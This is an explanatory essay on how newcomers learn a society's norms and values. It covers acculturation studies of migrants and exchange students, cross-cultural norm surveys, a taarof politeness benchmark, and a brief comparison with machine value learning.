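# How hard it is to learn a society's norms and values, and what makes it slow

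## What does it mean to learn a society's norms and values?

A society's norms are its shared, mostly unwritten rules about what behaviour is appropriate in a given situation. Its values are the general aims or standards, such as honesty or respect for elders, that its members care about and use to judge actions. People who grow up in a society pick up both as children. Others have to learn them later, by living among its members or by reading and watching from a distance. Psychologists use the word acculturation for the changes in people's behaviour, identity and values after contact with another culture. AI researchers work on a version of the same problem because they want machines to learn from data what people value. How hard it is to learn norms and values depends a good deal on what counts as having learned them.

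*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 scenarios to test how well language models (AI systems trained to predict text) handle taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. In one, a foreign engineer has just joined a firm in Iran, and her boss asks whether she wants a coffee as he gets up to pour his own. She should decline at first and accept later. In another, she is the chief executive, and an employee offers round a special tea from his own culture at the end of a meeting. She should take a cup, because refusing could come across as disrespectful.

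The engineer knows the norm if she can say in advance that her colleagues would expect her to refuse the coffee. She follows it if she does refuse, even when she badly wants one. She holds the value behind it if deference and modesty matter to her for their own sake, so that she would feel she had done something wrong by taking the coffee. An anthropologist can know a norm for decades without following it at home, and a nervous new hire can follow it exactly while thinking it silly.

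In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006) describes three ways people accept influence. In compliance, a person goes along to win approval or avoid punishment, and tends to do so only where the other party can observe her. In identification, she goes along because her tie to a person or group is part of how she sees herself, and the behaviour lasts while that tie is on her mind. In internalization, the behaviour fits her own values and tends to appear whenever those values are relevant, even if nobody is watching. Holding a norm, here, means internalizing it. Identification is the awkward case, because a person can follow a norm unobserved without holding it. The engineer might refuse coffee even among strangers in Tehran because she now thinks of herself as one of the team, and drop the habit when she changes jobs.

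Kelman tested the model on Black college freshmen in the United States, who heard a taped interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. He presented the speaker to some students as controlling rewards, to others as attractive, and to others as credible, then measured their opinions on three questionnaires. Opinions taken from the powerful speaker depended on whether he was monitoring the students, and those taken from the attractive speaker depended on whether he was salient to them. Opinions taken from the credible speaker depended on neither. This is good evidence that the processes differ, but it comes from one recorded message, and we can learn little from it about how many migrants end up in each condition.

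### Norms, and the values behind them

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, define social norms as informal, widely shared rules that people uphold through approval and disapproval rather than law. They surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours (such as arguing, kissing and eating) in 10 situations (such as at a funeral, in a library and on a bus). Participants rated how appropriate each combination was, and some also rated how common it was in a separate task.

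A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) reports an experiment that separated the two in a hospital parking garage. The researchers put handbills under the windscreen wipers of parked cars, with no bins nearby, and a hidden observer recorded what 139 returning drivers did. The researchers changed the descriptive norm by either cleaning the floor or covering it in rubbish, while the wider society's disapproval of littering stayed the same. When the floor was clean, 11% of drivers dropped the handbill on it, compared with 41% when it was littered. The gap grew to 6% against 54% when an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill of his own.

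This is a problem for a newcomer, because most of the evidence she sees is other people's conduct. A visitor who inferred the rule about litter from the dirty garage would get it wrong. According to McDonald and Crandall (2015), people conform to descriptive norms because they take others' behaviour as information, and to injunctive norms because of group pressure. So a newcomer may have to learn the injunctive norm from reactions, such as a frown or an awkward silence, which usually come only after somebody has done the wrong thing.

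Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values is the predominant one in the field, holds that values apply across actions and situations, whereas norms usually refer to particular ones. In *Understanding values* (2022), he adds that each person ranks values by importance, and that this ranking guides action when values compete. Almost everybody favours both tradition and independence, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

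The same value can lead to quite different norms. When an Iranian taxi driver says the ride is free, the passenger should insist on paying, whereas elsewhere the polite reply would be a warm thank-you. Either response could express consideration for the driver. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, looked for this pattern by asking students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for typical situations in which a given value matters. For "protecting the environment", 62% of the Brazilians and 3% of the Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin. In a follow-up, 84% of Brazilian students matched "living your own life and not following the crowd" to self-discipline, while 83% of British students matched it to freedom.

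The evidence is weaker than those examples suggest. Differences that large were rare, the samples were mostly students, and the researchers found many of the Indian answers hard to interpret. Brazilian and British students also agreed with each other, and with the researchers, on which value 86 of 137 examples belonged to. But the broader surveys that Hanel and colleagues review also suggest that values differ little between countries. On average, country of origin explains only 2–12% of the variation between individuals in how important they rate values. If that is right, many newcomers already hold values close to the local ones but still have to learn how people there act on them.

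### How researchers measure each achievement

Researchers measure how well learners know a society's norms and values by asking them to predict what locals would say or do and comparing their answers with the locals' own. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 30 of their scenarios to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people who typically learned the language from family while growing up elsewhere) and 11 non-Iranians. The results depended heavily on whether the scenario called for taarof.

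| Group | Expected answer, taarof called for | Expected answer, taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The non-Iranians did well where taarof was out of place, probably because the direct answer they would have given at home happened to be right. A score on such a test therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the learner. About 70% of the scenarios called for taarof, and the non-Iranians scored roughly 54% overall. If the proportions were reversed, the same people with the same knowledge would score about 70%.

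Another difficulty is that the participants did not know the purpose of the study and just responded to each situation, so anyone who knew the Iranian custom but preferred to say "yes, please" would have looked ignorant of it. A test that asks directly what locals would approve of avoids this problem, but it does not show whether the learner would act on the answer.

Researchers measure whether people follow norms by watching them. The hidden observer in the garage is close to ideal, because people may behave better when they know someone is watching. Researchers cannot watch a migrant's daily life for a year, so they often ask people how they manage instead. Even a complete record of behavior would not show why people follow or break a norm. The drivers who littered in the dirty garage presumably knew that people disapprove of littering. People can also break a rule because they lack self-control.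 *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which small children point at one of two trays of treats and then receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray because they cannot yet stop themselves, although they understand the rule and want the treats.

People's behavior can also be misleading about what they believe. For his doctoral research, Kelman had seventh-graders listen to a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then write essays giving their own views. The children he pressed hard, with instructions and an assured reward, conformed most in their essays, but those with more freedom to disagree changed their attitudes more.

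Researchers usually measure whether people hold a society's values with a questionnaire, on which people rate how important various values are to them or how strongly they feel they belong to the society. Because the differences between countries are small, an immigrant can match the local average on the day she arrives, without having learned anything. Abstract wording can also hide disagreement. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish respondents valued equality as much as people in other European countries did but endorsed gender equality less, and in Turkey the two attitudes were slightly negatively related. An immigrant from Turkey to one of those countries could give the same answer as her neighbours about "equality" and still disagree with them about who should stay home with the children. A sense of belonging is even weaker evidence, since in Kelman's scheme people can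 identify with a group without making its values their own. Questionnaires also don't always rule out compliance, since Kelman's freshmen gave different answers depending on whether they thought the powerful speaker would see them.

### Why "how hard is it?" has several answers

Learning a norm can be measured by the number of examples a learner needs or by how long it takes, which also depends on how often examples turn up. If a guest needs ten dinners to work out when to accept a second helping, and is invited twice a year, she will need five years. A lodger in a family home could learn the same rule in a fortnight, though it is equally difficult for both. Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that Persian speakers acquire taarof through years of immersion and social feedback, with little formal instruction, but those years could reflect a great deal of necessary practice or long waits between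 examples.

Final accuracy is also a separate measure, because some learners may improve quickly but then level off well below the locals. The share of learners who reach the locals' level is another, and an average can hide it. A group average of 60% could mean that everyone scored about 60%, or that half scored 90% and the rest 30%. An obstacle can affect one of these measures without affecting the others. For example, a newcomer with no local friends may take years longer to learn but need no more examples.

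Learners' accuracy should also be judged against that of native speakers rather than against 100%. Native speakers gave the expected answer in only 81.8% of the situations that called for taarof. Some of their misses may be carelessness, and some may be faults in the answer key, which the researchers compiled from academic and cultural references and had five native speakers review. But part of the reason is surely that Iranians differ from one another. The heritage speakers' 60% was a little under half of the way from the non-Iranians' 42.3% to the native speakers' 81.8%. That is a fairer description than "60% correct", though a rough one, because each group had only 11 people.

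A newcomer has to learn a distribution, such as roughly how many locals would refuse an offer of coffee, how strongly they feel about it, and ideally who they are. Eriksson and colleagues treat norms this way when they average many individuals' ratings to get a society's norm for each behaviour in each situation. They also found that norms change over time. Compared with a survey from twenty years earlier, their data showed norms that were more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Emigrants' children who learn the old country's norms from their parents may therefore learn a version that is a generation old.

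### The same task for a machine

People who settle abroad learn norms from examples and from other people's reactions. A machine would have roughly the same evidence, so immigrants' experience gives some idea of how much evidence the task takes. The comparison is only as good as the similarity between the learners, and people bring a human upbringing and usually some wish to be accepted. It is disputed whether motivation is the hard part for machines.

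Value learning is any process by which a machine infers what people value, or comes to pursue it, from data instead of a hand-written specification. Sotala divides the problem into two steps, learning human values and then acting on them, and complains that earlier proposals lacked a satisfactory definition of human values. A drug addict may want the drug but wish he didn't, and a machine that learned only from his choices would detect the craving but not that wish.

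Much of the technical work describes the problem using a reward function, which is the quantity a learning agent is trained, or assumed, to maximise. In that literature, the "value" of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on, which is a narrower meaning than in psychology. A dinner invitation has value in this sense because of the meal and the company that follow. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding form of the project, in which a machine infers from human behaviour an explicit function capturing what humans care about, and then maximises it. That goes beyond imitation, which at best matches human performance. It is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. A commenter under the essay objected that people given different life experiences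 end up with different values, so there may be no single complete function to find. A newcomer to a society also lacks a single target to learn, but here the variation is among the lives one person could have led.

Any learner, human or machine, also needs an inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions it holds before seeing evidence. These assumptions determine how it generalises from a few examples. Say the engineer watches a colleague decline the boss's coffee. She might conclude that one should always decline a first offer, decline offers from superiors, or decline drinks at work. A hundred more refusals of the boss's coffee would fit all three rules equally well, so the rule she adopts depends on what she found plausible beforehand. She would need to see a case like the employee's tea to discover that "always decline" is wrong.

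## How quickly do people learn the rules of a society they move to?

Psychologists use the term sociocultural adaptation for how well a newcomer manages everyday life in a new society. *The U-Curve on Trial* (Ward et al., 1998) tracked it in 35 Japanese students in New Zealand, who answered questionnaires within 24 hours of arriving and again after 4, 6 and 12 months. The students reported the most social difficulty on arrival, but it had dropped steeply by the fourth month and levelled off after that.

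These answers record how hard the students found things, but the students may have been wrong about how well they were doing. The foreign engineer in Iran who accepts her boss's coffee every morning could report no difficulty for months, because nobody has told her she is being rude. If a colleague tells her, she will know more about Iran but find living there harder. Self-reported ease is therefore only indirect evidence of knowledge, since people can report more difficulty as they learn more.

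### The U-curve

For decades, the best-known account of how newcomers adjust was the U-curve, in which adjustment starts high, dips, and climbs again. In this model, newcomers begin with a honeymoon, when everything about the new country fascinates them. They then reach a crisis and turn hostile to the country, recover as they learn more about the culture, and finally adjust fully. Demes and Geeraert (2015), in *The Highs and Lows of a Cultural Transition*, call the model "somewhat anecdotal in its basis" but grant that it has intuitive appeal.

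Testing whether newcomers' adjustment follows a U-curve requires tracking the same people from arrival. If researchers instead compare people who arrived last month with people who arrived three years ago, the second group will leave out anyone who hated the place and left. Ward and colleagues tracked the same students and found that social difficulty and depression were both worst on arrival, which does not fit a U-curve. The two were unrelated at first (a correlation of −0.05), so students who arrived more depressed were no more likely to find social life difficult. After a year they were modestly related (0.36). NAFSA, an American association for international education, quotes Ward as saying that the U-curve model "should be rejected".

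A study of thirty-five students of one nationality in one country is weak evidence against the U-curve, but larger studies point the same way. In *Adjustment of assistant English teachers in Japan*, Cannon surveyed 89 foreign teachers five times over a year and found little support for the U-curve. The teachers' job satisfaction fell steadily, but so did their uncertainty, and they seem to have become surer of what was going on around them. This is a good reason not to treat contentment as a sign of learning.

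Demes and Geeraert had by far the largest sample, 2,480 exchange students with an average age of 17. The students left 46 countries to spend 8 to 10 months with host families in 51 countries. They reported their stress twice before they travelled and then about 2 weeks, 2.5 months, 5 months and 8.5 months after arrival. Demes and Geeraert used a statistical method to group the students by how their stress changed, rather than averaging everyone into one curve. They also obtained the exchange organisation's records of who went home early.

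| Stress abroad, compared with before travel | Share of students | Went home early |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly lower throughout | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Slightly higher throughout | 40.6% | 3.7% |
| Rising to a peak in mid-stay, then falling | 4.9% | 13.3% |
| Much lower throughout | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Sharply higher on arrival, then falling | 3.2% | 17.2% |

The U-curve predicts that stress will peak mid-stay, but fewer than one student in twenty showed that pattern. Demes and Geeraert also looked for a group whose stress dropped on arrival and then returned to its old level, as it would after a honeymoon period, and found none. Moving abroad changed stress only a little for nearly nine students in ten. The few who had a bad time were several times as likely to go home early.

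These students had chosen to go, knew they would be coming back, and had a family and a school waiting for them. Demes and Geeraert expect large peaks to be more common among immigrants, because moving for good is a bigger upheaval. They also mention an earlier study of international students at an American university in which strain did peak in the middle. So the U-curve probably describes some people, but it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

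It is also not very plausible that newcomers' grasp of the rules declines for a time. Their enthusiasm for a country can collapse after three months, but they don't usually forget how to greet a neighbour. If they do report finding things harder for a while, this is more likely because they have begun to notice their mistakes.

### When the gains come

Ward's students answered no questionnaire between their first day and their fourth month, so most of their improvement could have come in the first week or in the fourth month. Data from the exchange students suggest that it may have come early. *A Tight Spot* (Geeraert, Li and colleagues, 2019) analysed how 889 of them rated their adaptation, as distinct from their stress, about 2 weeks and 5 months after arrival. The average was about 4.9 on a seven-point scale at 2 weeks and only 0.03 points higher at 5 months, a difference that could easily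 be due to chance.

Teenagers living with local families very likely learned something about local rules in four and a half months. Perhaps they learned the easy rules in the first two weeks, such as how to take the bus, what to call the teacher and whether to take their shoes off. If so, Ward's steep drop would have happened mostly in the first days, partly because students who have been in the country for less than a day can only guess how hard it will be.

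Another explanation is that Geeraert and colleagues averaged how easy students found it to adapt with how they felt, including how excited they were to be there and how homesick. If students became more competent but less excited, the average could stay the same. The questions about ease also covered more than norms. One was about how to behave in public, what to wear and what people find funny, but others were about the climate, the food and the pace of life. A student who had learned Finnish manners but still found the winter hard would score below the maximum.

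People may also raise their standards as they learn. After two weeks, a student might say things are easy if she can get through dinner without incident. By five months she may be trying to work out whether her host mother's silence means disapproval, and rate herself no higher although she understands far more. A questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the flat line is weak evidence that learning stops early.

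Departures can also distort the curve. Suppose five of ten newcomers score 3 and the other five score 5, for an average of 4. If two of the low scorers go home, the average rises to 4.25 although nobody has learned anything. This effect should be small among the exchange students, since only 111 of the 2,480 went home early. It would also have produced a false gain, and Geeraert and colleagues found no gain.

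Missing survey responses are a bigger problem than early returns. Only 1,141 of the students completed the final survey, and 465 filled in no survey while abroad. Demes and Geeraert found that the students who dropped out of the study had not been more stressed before they travelled than those who stayed in it. But students could have been calm at home and then stopped answering because the year was going badly. The early-return rates in the table imply that the analysis includes about 81 of the 111 students who went home early, so around 30 never answered a survey from abroad. Early return was therefore somewhat more common among the 465 students who never answered (about 6%) than among the rest (4%).

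### What goes with easier adaptation

Most research on what helps newcomers compares people at a single point in time. It can identify who finds life in a new country easier, which is not quite the same as who learns its rules faster. *A Meta-Analysis of Social and Contextual Correlates of Migrant Adaptation* (Bierwiaczonek, Vu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 1,114 such studies, covering 571,260 migrants, refugees, international students and expatriates.

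People tend to struggle slightly more in societies that differ more from their own, presumably because more of what they already know is wrong there. The pooled correlation between cultural distance and sociocultural adaptation was −0.16. It was −0.20 when newcomers rated the distance themselves and −0.08 when researchers calculated it from outside sources, such as surveys of national values. A correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the differences in adaptation between people. Some of the gap between the two correlations may arise because newcomers who are having a hard time conclude that the two countries must be very different. But national indexes are also crude. A farmer and a banker from the same country get the same score, and two countries with similar values can have quite different rules about who pays for lunch.

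Contact with locals had a correlation of 0.22 with sociocultural adaptation. The correlation for contact with people from the newcomer's own country was 0.18 lower, which is close to zero. This fits the idea that people learn local rules from those who follow them, but the same pattern would appear if newcomers who already understood the rules received more invitations. The results also varied a great deal between settings. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for contact with locals is between −0.11 and 0.54 in most settings, so in some places more contact may go with worse adaptation.

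Other social conditions were more strongly linked to adaptation than distance or contact. The correlation was −0.38 for perceived discrimination, 0.38 for feeling connected to the people around one, and 0.32 for support from a supervisor at work or university. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues conclude that factors related to learning a culture matter less than stress and social support. That may be right, but the result could also come from how adaptation was measured. If sociocultural adaptation scales mostly measure how comfortable people feel, then the things that make people comfortable will predict the scores best, whether or not they help anyone learn a norm. Bierwiaczonek and colleagues warn that questions about connectedness and questions about adaptation may measure related feelings, and that discrimination might be a result of not fitting in as well as a cause of it.

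The evidence on how language affects adaptation is limited. Geeraert and colleagues found that the number of languages a student spoke made no detectable difference to adaptation, and Demes and Geeraert found that students who spoke more languages were less stressed only at the start. But speaking French, Spanish and Italian gives a student little advantage in Thailand. Knowing the local language must matter more, if only because so much of the feedback newcomers get on their behaviour is spoken.

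In *Acculturation Timing among Newcomer and more Experienced Immigrant Youth*, Titzmann, Aumann and Lee (2023) studied when young immigrants begin to use German. They surveyed 820 adolescents in three successive years, all from ethnic German families who had moved to Germany from Eastern Europe. Most had spoken hardly any German on arrival. Titzmann and colleagues classed adolescents as "early" if they used German more than peers who had lived in Germany for a similar time. Recent arrivals were more likely to be early if they had felt prepared for the move, had wanted it and had taken part in the decision. Being early also predicted what share of their friends came from their own group, and how quickly that share changed.

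Some of these adolescents had begun to adapt before they left, so their date of arrival is a poor point from which to measure how long they took. Refugees who leave at a week's notice have no time to prepare in this way. The adolescents were also an unusually favourable case because their families had German roots, a right to immediate citizenship and state support. The attitudes people bring with them may matter too. *A longitudinal study of the adaptation of international students* (2008) found that students who had intended, before moving to the United States, to keep to their own culture had the lowest social adaptation there, though this does not establish that wanting to fit in makes people learn faster.

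### Strict societies

Psychologists call a country's culture "tight" if it has strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, and "loose" if it allows a wider range of behaviour. Geeraert and colleagues took tightness scores for 23 countries from an earlier survey and compared them with how well the exchange students said they had adapted.

Students in tighter countries reported poorer adaptation. Tightness ranged from 0.25 for Hungary to 1.19 for Malaysia, and each additional point went with an adaptation rating 0.54 points lower. The model therefore predicts a difference of about half a point, on the seven-point scale, between otherwise similar students in Hungary and Malaysia. Geeraert and colleagues suggest that newcomers to a tight society face stronger norms, and that people there are more likely to reprimand or shun them when they break one by accident.

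Students who had grown up in a tight country reported better adaptation wherever they went, and were less likely to go home early. Geeraert and colleagues think they have a better "normative radar" because they are used to watching for rules and controlling themselves. This would be a general skill at learning norms, separate from knowledge of any one country's norms. A tight destination was associated with lower adaptation among students who scored low on agreeableness, but not among those who scored high.

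Students who went to tight countries were at about the same disadvantage at 5 months as at 2 weeks. This disadvantage was in how hard they found it, so it doesn't show that they learned more slowly. Newcomers learn injunctive norms largely from other people's disapproval, and they get more of it in a tight society. They might well learn the rules faster in Japan than in Brazil and have a worse time doing so. Researchers would need to test newcomers' knowledge of the rules to find out.

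### Testing what newcomers know

Bunce (2020), in *Field evidence for two paths to cross-cultural competence*, tested people's knowledge of norms in a part of the Peruvian Amazon where two ethnic groups, the Matsigenka and the Mestizos, live near each other. The Matsigenka are an indigenous people, and those in the study lived in one community inside a national park. The Mestizos lived in two small towns just outside the park. Neither group saw much of the other in the mass media, so people had to learn the other group's norms by dealing with its members or by hearing from someone who had.

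Bunce wrote 14 short scenarios on which he expected Matsigenka and Mestizos to differ. In one, a man hired to prepare a field stops work at noon to visit a friend and comes back the next day to finish. In another, an old woman with two cooking pots dies, leaving one daughter who already has two pots and one who has none. Bunce first asked 79 Matsigenka and 82 Mestizos for their own opinions. 75% of the Matsigenka said they would give both pots to the daughter who had none, while 68% of the Mestizos would give one to each, typically "so that they don't fight".

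He later asked 103 of these people to guess how most members of each group had answered. To make them take it seriously, he wrote real answers on cards, had each person draw one from each group's pile, and paid about 15 US cents for each guess that matched the card. This has a clear advantage over asking people how easy they find the other group to deal with, because their guesses can be checked against the real answers.

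Bunce analysed the answers with item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners also use to score tests. The models estimate where each person stands on a scale and how well each question separates people at different points along it, whereas a simple score would count every question equally. The scale ran from answers typical of Mestizos to those typical of Matsigenka. Each person had one position for their own opinions, another for their guesses about their own group, and a third for their guesses about the other group. The models also estimated how different kinds of experience, such as schooling or wage labour, shifted those positions. Estimating these effects separately matters because the same person had often been to a Mestizo school, worked for a Mestizo employer and bought things in Mestizo shops.

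Bunce then measured how far a group's guesses were from the truth. If *p* is the share of people who really hold a norm, and *q* is the share of guessers who attribute it to them, the inaccuracy is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two shares are equal. If the Mestizos assumed the Matsigenka would divide the pots the way they themselves would, 32% would guess "both to the daughter with none". The true figure is 75%, so the inaccuracy would be 0.39. If 70% guessed it, the inaccuracy would be about 0.01.

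This measure can score people as inaccurate even when they know what most of a group thinks. Bunce asked people what *most* members of a group had said, so anyone who knew that 75% of the Matsigenka favoured the poorer daughter should have guessed that answer every time. If 99% of the guessers did so, their inaccuracy would be 0.60, far worse than the 0.13 they would get by tossing coins. The measure works only if people guess each answer about as often as the group's members gave it. This may explain a result about the Mestizos' knowledge of their own group. They had a 37% chance of approving of teachers who hit pupils for not learning, but only a 4% chance of guessing that another Mestizo would approve. That counts as the least accurate guess either group made about itself, although nearly all of them had correctly named the majority view.

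The general pattern is still plausible, and it agrees with what Bunce observed while living in these communities for a year and a half. People usually guessed more accurately about their own group than about the other. Some kinds of contact, but not others, were associated with better guesses about the other group without worse guesses about their own.

Matsigenka who had been educated among Mestizos, mostly at boarding schools, guessed Mestizo norms more accurately than those with no experience of Mestizos, and their own opinions were also more Mestizo-like. Bunce calls this the "replacement" path, because the other group's norms replace one's own. Mestizos who had hired Matsigenka labourers guessed Matsigenka norms more accurately than those who hadn't, but kept typically Mestizo opinions. Bunce calls this the "supplement" path. One employer had learned the rule about the half-finished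 field and followed it without adopting it. He explained that when a Matsigenka worker wants to leave for a while, he lets him, because otherwise the man gets angry and quits.

Bunce thinks bargaining power explains the difference. Pupils at a boarding school have to do things the teachers' way. Employers in a region short of labour have to get on with the Matsigenka workers they can find, but most employ at least as many Mestizos, so they still need Mestizo norms. Mestizos who had lived as a minority in a mainly indigenous community resembled the pupils. They guessed Matsigenka norms better and held more Matsigenka-like opinions themselves.

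Mestizos who lived with indigenous relatives, such as adopted children, guessed Matsigenka norms less accurately than employers did, perhaps because the children were the ones who had to adapt. If so, the amount of contact matters less than who suffers the consequences of a misunderstanding, and surveys that count hours spent with locals won't measure much of what makes people learn.

These findings are tentative, as Bunce says. Only 10 Matsigenka with a Mestizo education took part in the guessing, and Mestizos who already understood the Matsigenka may have been more likely to employ them. Bunce also interviewed people at one stage of their lives and recorded whether they had had a given kind of experience, but did not model how long it lasted. He can therefore tell which experiences are associated with knowing another group's norms, but not how many months of experience it takes to learn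 them.

### Rules that come up late

Some rules take years to learn because newcomers have no reason to encounter them sooner. In *Navigating cultural transitions during resettlement*, Andersson and Øverlien (2023) interviewed 48 refugees about two and a half years after they arrived in Norway, and again after about five years. The refugees had come without their parents, at an average age of just under 14.

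At both interviews, most of the young people knew that school was compulsory and that nobody was allowed to hit them. These rules affected them almost every day and differed sharply from what many had known at home. Two other features of Norwegian life came up mainly or only in the later interviews: Norwegians expect young people to be independent when they come of age, and Norwegians feel relatively little responsibility for their extended families. Many of the refugees said they went from a great deal of help to almost none, and suddenly had to manage everything by themselves.

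The later interviews asked more about life in Norway, so some of the refugees may have known these rules earlier without mentioning them. But a sixteen-year-old living in a flat with social workers on hand has few chances to learn how much Norwegians expect a twenty-year-old to manage alone.

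## Do newcomers come to hold the society's values, and does age at arrival matter?

After five years in Norway, a young refugee may have learned that Norwegians expect a twenty-year-old to look after herself, and still think it a cold way to treat family. She knows the norm, and probably follows it because she has no choice, but she doesn't hold the value behind it. According to the idea of a formative period, people acquire their basic values while growing up and mostly keep them for life, so she may never adopt this one. Rudnev (2013) contrasts this idea with the view that people in fast-changing conditions, including migrants, need to be able to change their values as well as their behaviour.

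If values form early, age at arrival should matter a lot. A girl who arrives at six would grow up with local values, while her father could live there for forty years and keep the ones he came with. But the studies designed to test this measured how strongly immigrants identify with their new country rather than their values. In Kelman's scheme, an immigrant can identify with a country without holding its values, and she can also share most of the locals' values without feeling that she belongs.

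### Telling age at arrival apart from time

In *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011) found only two earlier studies that directly addressed the question. In Minoura's (1992) study of Japanese children in the United States, those who had moved before age 15 reported that American experiences felt more natural to them than later arrivals did. Tsai, Ying and Lee (2000) found that Chinese immigrants who had arrived before age 12 identified more strongly with American ways of life than later arrivals did.

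Minoura's participants were all of high-school age when she interviewed them, so those who had arrived younger had also lived in America longer. If a seventeen-year-old who arrived at 5 feels more at home there than one who arrived at 15, the reason may be that early childhood is a special time for absorbing a culture, or just that the first has had twelve years to absorb it and the second only two. No statistical method can separate the effect of age at arrival from that of length of residence in such a sample. Tsai and colleagues had the same problem, because their participants were all of college age.

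In more recent work, too, it can be hard to separate the effect of age at arrival from that of length of stay. Lara (2018), in *Ethnic identities of immigrant and native adolescents*, asked 501 immigrant pupils aged 12 to 18 near Seville which ethnic labels described them best. About 27% used a Spanish label, alone or with one from their country of origin, and those who had arrived before the age of seven were more likely to do so. The link was weak (a Cramér's V of 0.16, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Pupils who had arrived before seven must also have lived in Spain for more than five years, while the average stay was four and a half years.

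To get round this, researchers need people of many different ages who arrived at many different ages, so that they can test whether identification grows faster in those who came young. A sensitive period means that the yearly gain depends on age at arrival. If everybody gains a tenth of a point a year, a person gains one point in ten years whether she arrived at 5 or at 45, and there is no sensitive period, even though children who grow up in the country end up far ahead of their parents. Statisticians test for a sensitive period with an interaction, a term in the model that multiplies age at arrival by years of residence. A coefficient of zero means that identification grows at the same rate whatever the age at arrival, and a negative one means that it grows more slowly in people who were older when they arrived.

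### Hong Kong immigrants in Vancouver

Cheung and colleagues recruited 232 people aged 18 to 60 who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. These immigrants had arrived between the ages of 1 and 50 and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. The researchers found 171 of them through a local organisation that helps Chinese immigrants, and the other 61 were students at the University of British Columbia. All of them filled in the Vancouver Index of Acculturation, a questionnaire that scores identification with the new country and with the heritage culture separately. One item measuring identification with Canada was "I enjoy typical North American jokes and humor".

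The analysis of Canadian identification covered the 202 people who had answered all the relevant questions, and it controlled for gender, English ability, the language of the questionnaire and where the researchers had found each person. Among people who had been in Canada for about 13 years, the average, each extra year of age at arrival was associated with an identification score 0.024 points lower. Somebody who came at 40 would score about 0.7 points below somebody who came at 10, on a scale where the plotted scores run from 3 to 9.

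The interaction was negative as well (−0.003, *p* = 0.012). Using the published coefficients, which are rounded, the gain in identification for each year in Canada comes to roughly

0.008 − 0.003 × (age at arrival − 19.5),

where 19.5 is the average age at arrival. For someone who arrived at 5, that is about half a point every ten years. For someone who arrived at 30 it is slightly negative, though Cheung and colleagues could not distinguish the decline from chance. They report that identification with Canada rose reliably with time only among people who had arrived before about 14.5.

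Cheung and colleagues explain in a note that they calculated the cut-off of 14.5 as the arrival age at which the estimated yearly gain stops being statistically significant. The estimate is still positive at that age and reaches zero only at an arrival age of about 25. If they had tested a few thousand people and found the same slopes, the cut-off would have been closer to 25, and with a smaller sample than theirs it would have been lower. Their model also assumes that the yearly gain shrinks by the same amount with every year of age at arrival, from 1 to 50, so it could not have detected a sudden drop at fourteen. To look for one, they would have had to compare it with a model that allowed a bend. The result is evidence that people who arrive younger come to identify faster, but the cut-off is little evidence that a window closes at about that age.

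Even the faster rate has other possible explanations. Since age is the sum of age at arrival and years of residence, the researchers could not include all three in the model, so the effect of getting older is mixed in with the other effects. Suppose people enjoy the popular culture around them most in their late twenties and less from then on, wherever they live. Over their first two decades in Canada, somebody who arrived at 5 would be approaching that peak and report rising identification, while somebody who arrived at 35 would be moving away from it and report falling identification, even if the two were equally able to take on a culture.

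The recruitment may also have biased the sample. A woman who came to Canada at 35 and still visits an organisation for Chinese immigrants twenty years later may well feel less at home in Canada than others who came when she did, and those others would have been less likely to end up in the study. And because every participant was an adult, anyone who had arrived at 5 had been in the country for at least 13 years. The study therefore has no data on how quickly small children come to identify with a country in their first years there, when a sensitive period should be easiest to see.

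Cheung and colleagues point out that children also have different experiences from adults after they arrive, such as going to elementary school and playing team sports. A 35-year-old who spent six hours a day for seven years in a Canadian classroom might come to feel quite Canadian too, but adults don't normally get that opportunity. The researchers also have a theoretical reason to suspect that the ability to learn a culture fades with age. Learning takes time and energy, so an animal does best to learn for a while and then specialise in what it has learned. Goslings fix on their mother shortly after hatching, and people find new languages harder to master as they get older. A sensitive period for learning a culture is therefore plausible, but the Vancouver data can't separate the effect of a fading ability to learn from the effect of different experiences after arrival.

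Age at arrival and time in Canada had no detectable relation to how strongly people identified with Chinese culture. The younger arrivals seem to have added a Canadian identity without losing the Chinese one, much as Bunce's employers learned Matsigenka norms without giving up their own. This may be unusually easy in Vancouver, because immigrants from Hong Kong were close to a tenth of the city's population.

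### The American follow-up

Four years later, the same researchers looked for the pattern in a broader population, surveying 569 immigrants to the United States online for *US Immigrants’ Patterns of Acculturation are Sensitive to Their Age* (2015). Acculturation was again lower among people who had arrived older and higher among those who had been in the country longer. But this time it rose with years in the country at the same rate regardless of age at arrival, so the study did not find the sensitive window again.

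The first result may have been partly luck. An interaction with a *p*-value of 0.012 in a sample of 202 often shrinks when researchers test it again, and the second sample was well over twice the size. The absence of a significant interaction in America does not rule out a small one, but it makes a strong one unlikely, at least among the sort of people who answered.

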